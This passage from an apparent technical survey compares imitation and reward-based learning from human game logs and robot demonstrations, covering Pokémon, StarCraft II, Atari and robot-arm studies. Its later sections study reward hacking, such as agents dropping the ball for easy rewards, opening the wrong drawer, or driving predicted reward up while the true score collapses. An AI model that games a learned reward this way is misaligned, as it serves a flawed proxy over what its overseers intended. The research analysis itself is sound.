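These ratings don't show how much the rewards helped, because the only clone on the ladder was the smallest one. It won 140 of its 378 battles, and the large agent trained with rewards won 221 of 446. But the agents differed in size as well as in loss, and their win rates aren't directly comparable because the site gives stronger players stronger opponents.

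### The gain from self-play

Later Metamon agents reached ratings of 64 to 80%, which put them in the top 10% of active players. To train them, Grigsby and colleagues had agents play one another on a private server, with deliberately unusual teams, and added these battles to the human dataset. The final model, SyntheticRL-V2, trained on about 5 million trajectories, of which only about 1 million came from the human dataset. Its training also used better guesses for the missing actions and a more accurate way of predicting values.

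No clone was trained on the same mixture, so the rise from 41–58% to 64–80% does not measure the benefit of rewards. Rewards probably helped the agent learn from the new battles, because most decisions in the enlarged dataset were at a beginner or intermediate level, and a clone would have copied the bad ones too.

After extra self-play training on battles with realistic teams, one agent beat its earlier version in 59 to 64% of games, but its results against people on the ladder improved inconsistently.

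Karten and colleagues report ratings for newer agents in their 2026 paper on the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition and benchmark built partly on Metamon. The strongest of these agents, Kakuna, has 142 million parameters and dates from December 2025.

| Generation of the game | SyntheticRL-V2 | Kakuna |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 82% |
| 2 | 68% | 70% |
| 3 | 64% | 63% |
| 4 | 66% | 64% |
| 9 | Not rated | 71% |

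SyntheticRL-V2 reached 80% in Generation 1 before a tournament brought top players onto the ladder with new, low-rated accounts. Kakuna improved on SyntheticRL-V2 mainly in Generation 1. The training data for the strongest agents included 18 million self-play trajectories, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well training on human data alone works.

The winner of the competition's Generation 1 event started with only human battles and cut their share of the training data to 10% over six rounds to reduce the influence of poor decisions. A search program won the Generation 9 event, beating its last opponent by 50 games to 14.

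*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also combined human data with new play. It trained a clone on more than 700,000 logs of double battles, in which each side has two Pokémon on the field, then improved copies of it through reinforcement learning in new games. Across four settings with different numbers of teams, the clone ranked between sixth and eighth of 11 agents. The copy that trained against itself came first three times and third once. Agents that trained by self-play without human data also ranked above the clone, but below most of the agents that started from it. The human battles were therefore a useful starting point, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of *recorded* rewards.

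### StarCraft II: a few methods succeeded

In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) compared cloning with reward-based learning on 1.4 million human games of StarCraft II. They kept only games by the top 22% of ranked players and treated each side's play as a separate episode. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

During training, the agents' inputs included the skill rating of the player they were learning from. The researchers set this input to its maximum when the agents played, so even the plain clone could favour the best players' habits. The ratings below use Elo, a scale on which a larger gap between two ratings means a more one-sided match.

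| Agent | How it uses the results of games | Elo rating | Wins against the built-in bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Not at all | 1380 | 88% |
| Fine-tuned cloning | Finishes by copying only top players' wins | 1485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | Favours actions that improve the predicted result | 1548 | 98% |
| Emphatic offline actor-critic | The same, with more stable weighting | 1563 | 97% |
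| MuZero with search | Looks ahead using predicted results | 1578 | 95% |

By the usual Elo formula, the last three agents would beat the plain clone in about 72 to 76% of games, but the fine-tuned clone in only 59 to 63%. Fine-tuning also makes simple use of recorded rewards by discarding games that the player lost. It achieved more than half of the last three agents' improvement over plain cloning.

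The paper also reports a 90% win rate against the original AlphaStar clone. This overstates the benefit of rewards, because the original clone had an Elo rating of only 1171 and even the new plain clone would be expected to beat it about 77% of the time.

The offline actor-critic starts as a copy of the clone. A separate network, V, learns to predict the final result from the current position. Suppose V predicts 0.2 before an action, equivalent to winning 60% of games, and 0.4 afterwards. Ignoring discounting, the increase of 0.2 makes the agent more likely to repeat the action, while a decrease would make it less likely.

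V stays fixed while the agent improves, so it still predicts how well the human players would have done. When Mathieu and colleagues updated it to follow the agent's new policy, the win rate rose and then fell. MuZero had a similar problem. Looking ahead helped during play, but looking ahead during training made the policy collapse onto a few actions with overestimated values.

Most of the other methods did no better than cloning. Offline Q-learning did not win any games against the built-in bot. BCQ, which limits the agent to actions likely in the log, also failed to beat the clones, as did a method that conditions its actions on a target return. Critic-regularized regression, which Grigsby and colleagues used as the basis for their binary loss, failed to beat them too. A loss that works on Pokémon logs may therefore fail on another game's logs.

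### Human demonstrations of robot tasks

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, recorded people controlling robot arms remotely. The agents' only reward was for completing the task. The table gives success rates on some of the simulated tasks. Of the methods in the table, only BCQ and CQL use the reward.

| Task and source of data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
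|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, trained agents | 65% | 71% | 91% | 64% |
| Move a can, trained agents | 65% | 69% | 75% | 1% |
| Move a can, one experienced person | 95% | 100% | 89% | 38% |
| Put a nut on a rod, one experienced person | 79% | 84% | 50% | 5% |
| Put a nut on a rod, six people of mixed skill | 53% | 78% | 14% | 1% |
| Move a can, equal successes and failures by one person | 64% | 70% | 45% | 6% |

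BCQ beat cloning on the data from trained agents but never on the human data, where it tied only on cube lifting, with both succeeding every time. CQL also did badly at moving the can when it learned from trained agents, so human data can't be the only reason it failed.

In the last row, BCQ did worse than a clone that copied both successes and failures, even though the data should have favoured learning from rewards. One person had recorded a success and a failure from each of 100 starting positions, and the rewards distinguished the two. In each failure, the can ended up outside the bin. A method called IRIS, which combines memory with learned values, succeeded 75% of the time. This was slightly better than cloning with memory, but the researchers trained only three agents with each method.

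The result can also depend on how good the clone is. A 2026 text also called *Reinforcement Learning* compares methods on human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen. An ordinary clone scored 26, and one built on a diffusion model, which can represent several distinct ways of doing the same thing, scored 61. One of the six reward-based methods scored 69, but the other five scored 8 or less. A reward-based method that beats a weak clone is therefore poor evidence that the rewards were necessary.

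### Why the results differ

| | Pokémon | StarCraft II | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of human data | 950,000 trajectories | 2.8 million episodes | 200 or 300 demonstrations per task |
| Skill | All levels | Top 22% of ranked players | One experienced person, or six of mixed skill |
| Reward | Win or loss, with small rewards along the way | Win, loss or draw | Completing the task |
| Average length | About 40 steps | About 1,250 steps | Varied by task |
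| Memory | All the main agents | None of the main agents | Some agents |

Recorded rewards are most useful when the log contains bad decisions to avoid. The Pokémon data had many, while the StarCraft researchers had already removed weaker players from their data. But a method that stays close to the logged actions will also stay close to the bad ones. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a limit on performance, and raises the limit by replacing some logged actions with ones that have higher estimated values.

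Mixing skill levels did not help the reward-based methods in the robot study. For the nut task, Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 demonstrations by the least experienced people to 100 by the best. BCQ's success rate fell from 32% to 15%, and ordinary cloning's fell from 59% to 47%. Cloning with memory improved from 66% to 73%.

**Amount of data.** The robot datasets were far smaller than the game logs. The datasets from trained agents, on which BCQ did well, had 300 episodes from each of several stages of training. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if an offline method can't beat cloning, the data may contain too little information to allow improvement, or the value estimates may be overfitted. Both explanations seem plausible with a few hundred demonstrations.

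Cloning can sometimes work with much less than the full dataset. The StarCraft clone did nearly as well with 10% of the episodes. *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) found that a clone could reach 90% of its full performance with 1 to 5% of the data. That data came from simulated robots, and a strong agent had relabelled most of the actions, so cloning from human logs may take more data. But Mandlekar and colleagues found that halving the number of human demonstrations substantially reduced performance on the harder robot tasks.

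Keeping only the best games can remove too much training data. A StarCraft agent trained to copy human play from all 2.8 million episodes beat the built-in bot 84% of the time. Its win rate fell to 65% when it was trained on only the 65,000 episodes by players rated above 6,000, and to 51% when it was trained on only those players' wins. Training on all the episodes first and then on top players' wins worked best, at 89%.

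**Sparse rewards.** A Pokémon agent gets some reward for damage within a turn or two, but a StarCraft agent has to connect an early decision with a result more than a thousand steps later. The successful StarCraft methods trained V directly on the final result, so they didn't have to pass estimates back through all those steps. Methods can therefore succeed with sparse rewards, though such rewards may have contributed to the failure of Q-learning. In the robot data, weaker operators took longer to finish, so a reward for completion reflected their skill only indirectly.

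Some games hide information that players have to remember, such as which opposing Pokémon they have seen or what their StarCraft scouts found. All the Metamon agents in the main comparison could use the earlier turns of a battle, so differences in memory do not explain why rewards helped there. In the robot study, BCQ and CQL lacked the memory that some cloning agents had, but they usually lost to cloning without memory too.

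Better memory might reduce the gap in StarCraft. A clone with a transformer for memory and twice the usual training beat the built-in bot 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the plain clone and 93% for the actor-critic agents under similar playing settings. Mathieu and colleagues did not give the reward-based agents the same memory.

**Choosing a model without test play.** An agent's quality can change a lot during training, so it matters which saved version is used. Mandlekar and colleagues tested every saved version in the simulator and reported the best. When they instead used the final version, or the one that best predicted unseen human actions, performance was 10 to 100% lower. On the pen task, the diffusion clone scored 67 when the researchers could test versions in play before choosing one, and 61 when they could not.

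Test play was also available in the two game studies. Mathieu and colleagues allowed it for tuning, but not for collecting training data. Grigsby and colleagues used it to compare agents, but their reward-based agents showed no sign of getting worse over long training, so which version they chose probably mattered less. A studio with only a log can expect worse results than those published, especially from methods that need careful tuning.

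None of these studies varied all five factors separately, so the explanations are tentative.

### Can a dataset show in advance whether rewards will help?

Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, propose a way to estimate a dataset's quality without training an agent. They first fit a value function Q to the logged play. They then pair the logged actions a with random actions a′ in the same states and give each pair the cost

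Q(s, a′) − ‖a′ − a‖²

where the second term is the squared distance between the actions. The *Bellman–Wasserstein distance* is roughly the lowest average cost of matching the two sets of actions. It takes about ten minutes to calculate on an old graphics card, around a tenth of the time needed to train a full policy.

The researchers compared this measure with the average score of seven methods, one of which was cloning. These are the results for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot:

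| Quality of the data | Average reward per step | Bellman–Wasserstein distance | Average score of seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.84 | 22 | 11 |
| Medium | 3.10 | 306 | 62 |
| Mixed, from random to medium | 2.38 | 238 | 76 |
| Medium and expert | 3.36 | 357 | 93 |
| Expert | 3.61 | 391 | 100 |

The measure generally rises with the score, and on a larger collection of datasets it correlated with the score more strongly than the alternatives did. But it ranks the mixed data below the medium data, even though agents learned more from the mixed data. This mistake is important because rewards are supposed to be most useful on mixed data. In this table, the average reward ranks the datasets in the same order as the new measure.

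There are other reasons to be cautious about the measure. Asadulaev and colleagues describe it as a distance from random behaviour, but their formula gives a lower cost when the logged actions are further from the random ones, so it may mostly reflect the value estimates. The score it predicts also combines cloning with reward-based methods, so a high value suggests that agents will do well but doesn't show which approach will do better. The tests used only data from trained agents in tasks with continuous actions. Pokémon moves are discrete, so they would need a new definition of distance.

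Such predictions are difficult even for closely related choices. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests rules for deciding whether an agent that continues training in new games should rely more on its existing policy or on the old dataset. A rule based on value estimates was right in 32 of 63 cases, and a rule based on a clone's performance was right in 26.

Average reward is uninformative for a log of two-player matches, because every win is also a loss for the other side. A studio could instead fit a value function to some of the matches and check whether it predicts the winners of the rest. Grigsby and colleagues found that their agent's value estimates could identify lost positions in live battles. Estimates that fail to predict winners are unlikely to be a good basis for choosing actions, but predicting winners is not enough, because an estimate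 can be accurate about a lost position without showing which move would have saved it.

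## Can a learned reward take an agent beyond the players it came from?

An agent trained on a game's own score can earn more reward by beating the best score in the log. A reward inferred from the log may not offer that gain, because the original form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes the players' choices were already optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that maximum entropy methods have much the same limit. These methods allow for occasional mistakes but still infer a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal.

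Suppose a timed version of the maze contains 20 coins, and three players collect 2, 5 and 9 of them. An analyst who assumes the best player was optimal has to infer a reward that explains why she left 11 coins behind. That reward might give those coins no value, or it might penalize the squares they lay on. An agent trained on either reward will leave them behind too.

### Ranking games from worse to better

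Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX, only asks that better games get a higher total reward. Someone ranks the games, and a neural network r(s) learns to reproduce the ranking by minimising

L = −Σ ln [exp R(better) / (exp R(worse) + exp R(better))]

where R is the sum of r(s) over a game and the outer sum runs over all ranked pairs. The fraction is the predicted probability that the better game wins the comparison. For the three players, the loss depends on the reward per coin as follows:

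| Reward per coin | Predicted chance that 9 coins beat 5 | Loss over all three pairs | Predicted return for 20 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.36 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 12% | 7.36 | −10 |

Behaviour alone can't rule out the zero reward or the reversed one, but the ranking is evidence against both. At 0.5 per coin, the best player's 9-coin game is worth 4.5 and a 20-coin game is worth 10, so an agent gets more reward for collecting more coins than she did. But the ranking doesn't guarantee that the reward is right. If the better players also spent more time in the north of the maze, the network could learn to reward being there.

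T-REX needs no record of the players' actions, and it can infer the reward without playing the game. Twelve games give only 66 pairs, very few for a network that takes screen images as input, so Brown and colleagues cut the games into clips. For most Atari games they used 6,000 pairs of clips, each clip 50 to 100 observations long, and labelled the clip from the higher-ranked game as better. Some labels are wrong, because a good game can contain a weak stretch. The clip from the better game never started earlier than the other clip, so no label taught the network to rate the opening of a good game above a later stage of a poor one.

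When two clips are the same length, a fixed reward or penalty per step cancels out, so comparing them can't directly teach the network that finishing sooner is better. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on short clips scored no points, and the researchers had to compare thinned-out recordings of full games instead.

### Machine-made and human demonstrations

In the main Atari tests, the demonstrations came from versions of an agent saved during training and were ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, it scored 221 against a best demonstration of 32. A form of cloning that also works without recorded actions scored below the average demonstration in every game.

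The exceptions show how the reward can go wrong. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, T-REX scored zero. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a decisive result. The largest gain, in Q*bert, was partly luck. The agent scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800, even though the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which appeared in none of the demonstrations.

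A separate test used novices' games from the public Atari Grand Challenge dataset. The researchers chose 12 games for each title and ranked them by recorded score.

| Game | Best novice | Average novice | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275 | 0 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818 | 551 |
| Q*bert | 875 | 440 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864 | 20,000 |

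T-REX can take an agent well beyond human players, at least when those players are novices and the ranking is accurate. It failed in the two games that involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several goals.

Brown and colleagues tested human *rankings* only on the machine-made games. Paid online workers watched pairs of videos, and the majority choice matched the true order in 59 to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In Enduro, where the workers' choices were least accurate, T-REX's score fell from 587 to almost zero. Neither test combined human play with human rankings.

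The order of play in a log may also serve as a ranking. On simulated robot tasks, the researchers ranked an agent's episodes in the order it produced them, assuming that it improved with practice, and mostly got results comparable to those from true rankings. Game servers record dates too, but a player who gets tired or switches to a new character may play worse for a while.

### Ranking a stored log

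T-REX still trains its agent in the game, for 50 million frames in the Atari tests. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, removed that step. Their method, developed mainly at the games company Electronic Arts, ranks some of the trajectories in a log, trains a T-REX reward on them and writes that reward into every step of the full dataset. An offline algorithm called TD3+BC then looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

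λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the logged action and λ sets the weight of the value estimate Q. The squared term keeps the agent close to the log, so it has less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.

The table compares TROFI with cloning and with the same offline algorithm trained on other rewards. Scores are comparable only within a row. "Medium" data came from a partly trained agent, and "replay" data came from that agent's earlier training.

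| Dataset | Cloning | Constant reward | Random reward | True reward | TROFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 30.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 | 59.3 | 80.3 |
| Walker, medium replay | 8.3 | 25.7 | 12.6 | 78.1 | 52.7 |
| Hopper, expert | 111.5 | 95.1 | 14.1 | 110.2 | 111.3 |
| 3D city game | 33.8 | 33.1 | 17.5 | 34.4 | 34.5 |

The constant and random rewards are the control that Li and colleagues recommend. On the medium Hopper data, TROFI beat both by a wide margin, so the learned reward clearly mattered. On the expert Hopper data, it beat both but did no better than cloning. In the 3D game, an agent given the same reward at every step did nearly as well as TROFI, so the result is weak evidence that the learned reward helped.

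Agents trained with TROFI sometimes outperformed agents trained on the true reward. This may be because the learned rewards had values that were easier for the algorithm to work with, rather than because they captured a better goal. On one running task, Sestini and colleagues rescaled the true reward to resemble the learned one, and performance improved.

Ranking 5% of the trajectories was usually enough, which meant only ten trajectories for one Hopper dataset. But the game data consisted of 200,000 steps from a trained agent, and a program ranked the trajectories by their true returns. TROFI is intended for logs from real players, but the paper does not test it on them.

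### Comparisons during training: the 2018 Atari study

A ranking made in advance covers only the play that was in the log. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), instead collected judgements on the agent's own play as it trained. They used nine Atari games and between three and nine episodes of each by an expert game tester. The agent could not see the score. Training worked as follows:

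1. Train the agent to copy the tester.
2. Let it play, and pick random pairs of clips from its games, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long.
3. Ask a judge which clip in each pair is closer to the goal. The judge may also declare a tie or reject the pair as impossible to compare.
4. Train a reward model on the answers, using the same kind of pairwise loss as T-REX.
5. Train the agent on the model's rewards, while still pushing it to prefer the tester's actions in the situations she recorded.
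6. Go back to step 2.

The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 of them before the main training began. Other schedules had half, a quarter or a sixth as many. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person can label 750 pairs an hour, so the full schedule takes about nine hours. The labelled clips cover less than 1% of the agent's 50 million steps.

Some runs added automatic labels. The program paired each clip from the agent's early play with a random clip of the tester's and marked the tester's as better. This turned the first 500 pairs into 1,000 extra labels without taking any human time. In most runs the judge was also a program, which compared the clips' true scores.

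The table shows results with automatic labels, the full schedule and the program as judge. The last column shows results for the same learning algorithm trained on the true score.

| Game | Tester's average | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
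| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the agent to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, but it beat the tester, whose play it had copied, much less often. Ibarz and colleagues count only Pong and Enduro as superhuman. The Breakout agent also passed the tester's best score of 79, but its results varied greatly between runs. In the other six games, the agent remained well below the tester, even where it beat pure imitation. The learned reward can't be the only cause, because the same algorithm fell short of the tester in five of those six games even when it trained on the true score.

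Comparisons also don't record how much better the preferred clip is. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label when it loses to one worth 11 as when it loses to one worth 100. In Seaquest, this made it hard for the model to learn how much more the agent could earn by rescuing divers than by shooting enemies.

#### Where demonstrations and human labels hurt

Demonstrations were essential in some games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress, because they never reached anything worth comparing. In the games where demonstrations helped, using 20% of them, typically one episode, improved performance significantly.

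In Enduro, where the tester was relatively weak, the demonstrations held the agent back because the pressure to prefer her actions (step 5) kept working against the reward. Gradually removing that pressure improved the Enduro agent but made the agents worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The automatic labels hurt in Breakout because the tester never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it, so preferring her clips taught the model to undervalue it. In Private Eye, by contrast, the agent did much worse with comparisons unless it also had the automatic labels.

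In separate runs, contractors with no background in reinforcement learning replaced the program as judge. The agents did about as well in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled 5 to 10% of pairs, which noticeably hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in most other games.

The bigger problem was that the contractors tried to teach something other than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes got more reward by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart. If the aim is to play as the contractors wanted, the score is an imperfect measure of failure, but dropping the ball was a failure by their standard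 too.

### Choosing among the players' habits

A studio may care more about how an agent behaves than how highly it scores. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play in Bleeding Edge, a team combat game for consoles. The agent's only input was the screen. At the start of a match, players run to one of three jump pads that launch them onto the main island. The researchers wanted the agent to choose one particular pad every time.

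The clone reached some pad in 56% of attempts, and in 89% after further training on 300 successful human runs. A program then ranked the agent's own runs, putting the chosen pad above the other two, any pad above none, and faster runs above slower ones. A reward model built on the clone's network predicted more than 90% of these rankings correctly after about 100 comparisons. The researchers estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in under an hour.

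After about a day of further play on this reward, the agent took the left pad consistently, but with the same training it succeeded on the right pad only about 40% of the time. Almost none of its successful runs to the right pad began from the right-hand starting points, so it rarely earned reward from there to learn from. The researchers fixed this by first training the agent to copy the 20% of its runs that the reward model rated highest.

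The agent became more reliable than the original clone, but it learned to select something players already did. Becoming more skilled than the players requires behaviour that the log may not contain.

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical account of why starting from a clone saves comparisons. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, lets the agent explore only policies that the demonstrations make plausible. Over T rounds of comparisons, its total shortfall from the best policy grows no faster than roughly

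√T × √ln(1 + T/n) + √T / √(nγ_min)

where n is the number of demonstrations and γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any situation. If n rises from T to 100T, the first term shrinks by a factor of about 8 and the second by 10. But the proof assumes that the demonstrator already follows the best policy. It guarantees that an agent can catch up with her quickly, and can't show that it will overtake her.

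### When the predicted reward rises and the score falls

An agent that seeks a learned reward may obtain it in ways nobody intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the agent exploits a bug in the environment. Designers usually fix a flawed reward by changing it.

Ibarz and colleagues tested their learned rewards for flaws by freezing the finished reward model from each game's best run and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained alongside a changing model, although a finished model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. As training went on, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed.

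A reward model is reliable only for situations similar to its training clips. Elsewhere it rates some situations too low and others too high, and training pushes the agent towards the ones it overrates, much as offline learning favours overestimated actions. In the original runs, clips of the resulting behaviour soon reached the judge, who marked them down, and the next version of the model rewarded that behaviour less. This correction stops when the model is frozen. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in score while labelling continued, but persistent reward hacking only after labelling had stopped.

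Continued labelling requires someone to be available throughout training, and the contractors labelled new clips about every six hours. It also requires the agent to play the game, so a studio that has only a log can't use it. And it may produce a good agent without producing a reward that can train another one.

#### Why good play makes a fragile reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied that last problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using a simulated running task and a program that judged pairs of clips. They varied how much the original agent practised, up to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original agent improved, but a new agent trained on the finished reward did worse. The researchers suspect that most of the clips showed good running, so the reward model had learned little about how to get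 from bad running to good running. A log of expert play could have the same weakness.

In a smaller test, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. It rarely entered the other room, so nothing constrained the reward model there, and some models gave that room the highest reward. New agents trained on a single model often earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five models, their errors partly cancelled, and every new agent trained on the average did at least as well as the original.

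Bad play can also be useful training data. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, labelled 50,000 steps of random behaviour with the lowest possible reward and trained the reward model on them before asking for any judgements. This significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 tests on simulated robots and never made it significantly worse. It also worked in a study with 16 people. The method depends on the play being almost worthless. Beginners' games contain some good moves, and giving those the lowest reward would train the model to undervalue them.

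Combining demonstrations with comparisons creates new difficulties. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a feedback loop: the higher the model already rates a demonstration, the more training raises its reward. Training therefore reinforces any arbitrary preference among the demonstrations that the model starts with. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on demonstrations almost stopped learning when it was switched to comparisons. Keeping the original reward and training a separate correction to add to it worked much better.

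#### Rising success can hide the problem

Recent robot studies show that the usual checks can miss reward hacking. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer, using a reward model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training the same policy on the true outcome instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, training on the learned reward raised wrong-drawer failures from 8% to 24% of trials.

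Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that penalises departures from the starting policy. The ideal new probability of an outcome is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. An outcome becomes more common if it scores well above the outcomes it can replace, even if it isn't the best. The following invented figures use β = 0.5:

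| Outcome | Share before | Reward | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right drawer | 20% | 0.80 | 43% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 10% | 0.75 | 20% |
| Opens neither | 70% | 0.10 | 37% |

Both kinds of opening roughly double because they replace attempts that achieved nothing. Similarly, the real reward model seemed accurate because most failures were easy to recognise. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer one, which is little better than chance.

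To correct this, the researchers rendered each attempt again with the other objects in their original places, so that moving them earned no reward. This removed almost all of the increase. A game engine could do something similar, but a studio would have to know which objects were irrelevant to the goal.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on rewards from a general vision-language model earned increasing predicted reward on an assembly task but never completed it, because the model often marked the task as complete too early. The paper's own method uses demonstrations to correct such a model.

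#### How hard should an agent pursue a learned reward?

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied robots that start from a clone and use a learned reward to improve on it at each step. The planner generates 256 variations on what the clone would do, scores them and acts on a weighted average of them. A harder search puts more of the weight on the plans with the highest scores. Bakshi and Bose prove that

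|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σ × s

Here σ measures how much the reward model's error varies between plans, and s measures how selective the planner is. If it spreads its weight evenly over the best k of N plans, then

s = √(N/k − 1)

With 256 plans, s is 1 if the planner averages the best 128 and about 16 if it takes only the top one. If the scores follow a bell curve, this change raises the predicted gain only from about 0.8 to 2.8 standard deviations, so the possible error grows much faster than the predicted gain.

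In one test, the reward was learned from 300 comparisons by one of the researchers, who didn't know which policy had produced each clip. The clone opened a drawer in all 10 attempts. The robot succeeded in all 20 attempts with a gentle search, and in none with a hard search. Across the tasks, hard searches cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the reward models still predicted 75 to 97% of unseen labels correctly. When a program made 2,000 comparisons, a hard search became safe for the drawer task but not for a plate-sliding task.

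The safest remedy was to limit the search based on errors on the planner's own proposals, which the researchers estimated from 100 ranked pairs. This kept 86 to 94% of the clone's return on the drawer and plate tasks, so it prevented a large loss but did not improve on the clone. Collecting labels on the planner's own trajectories helped most.
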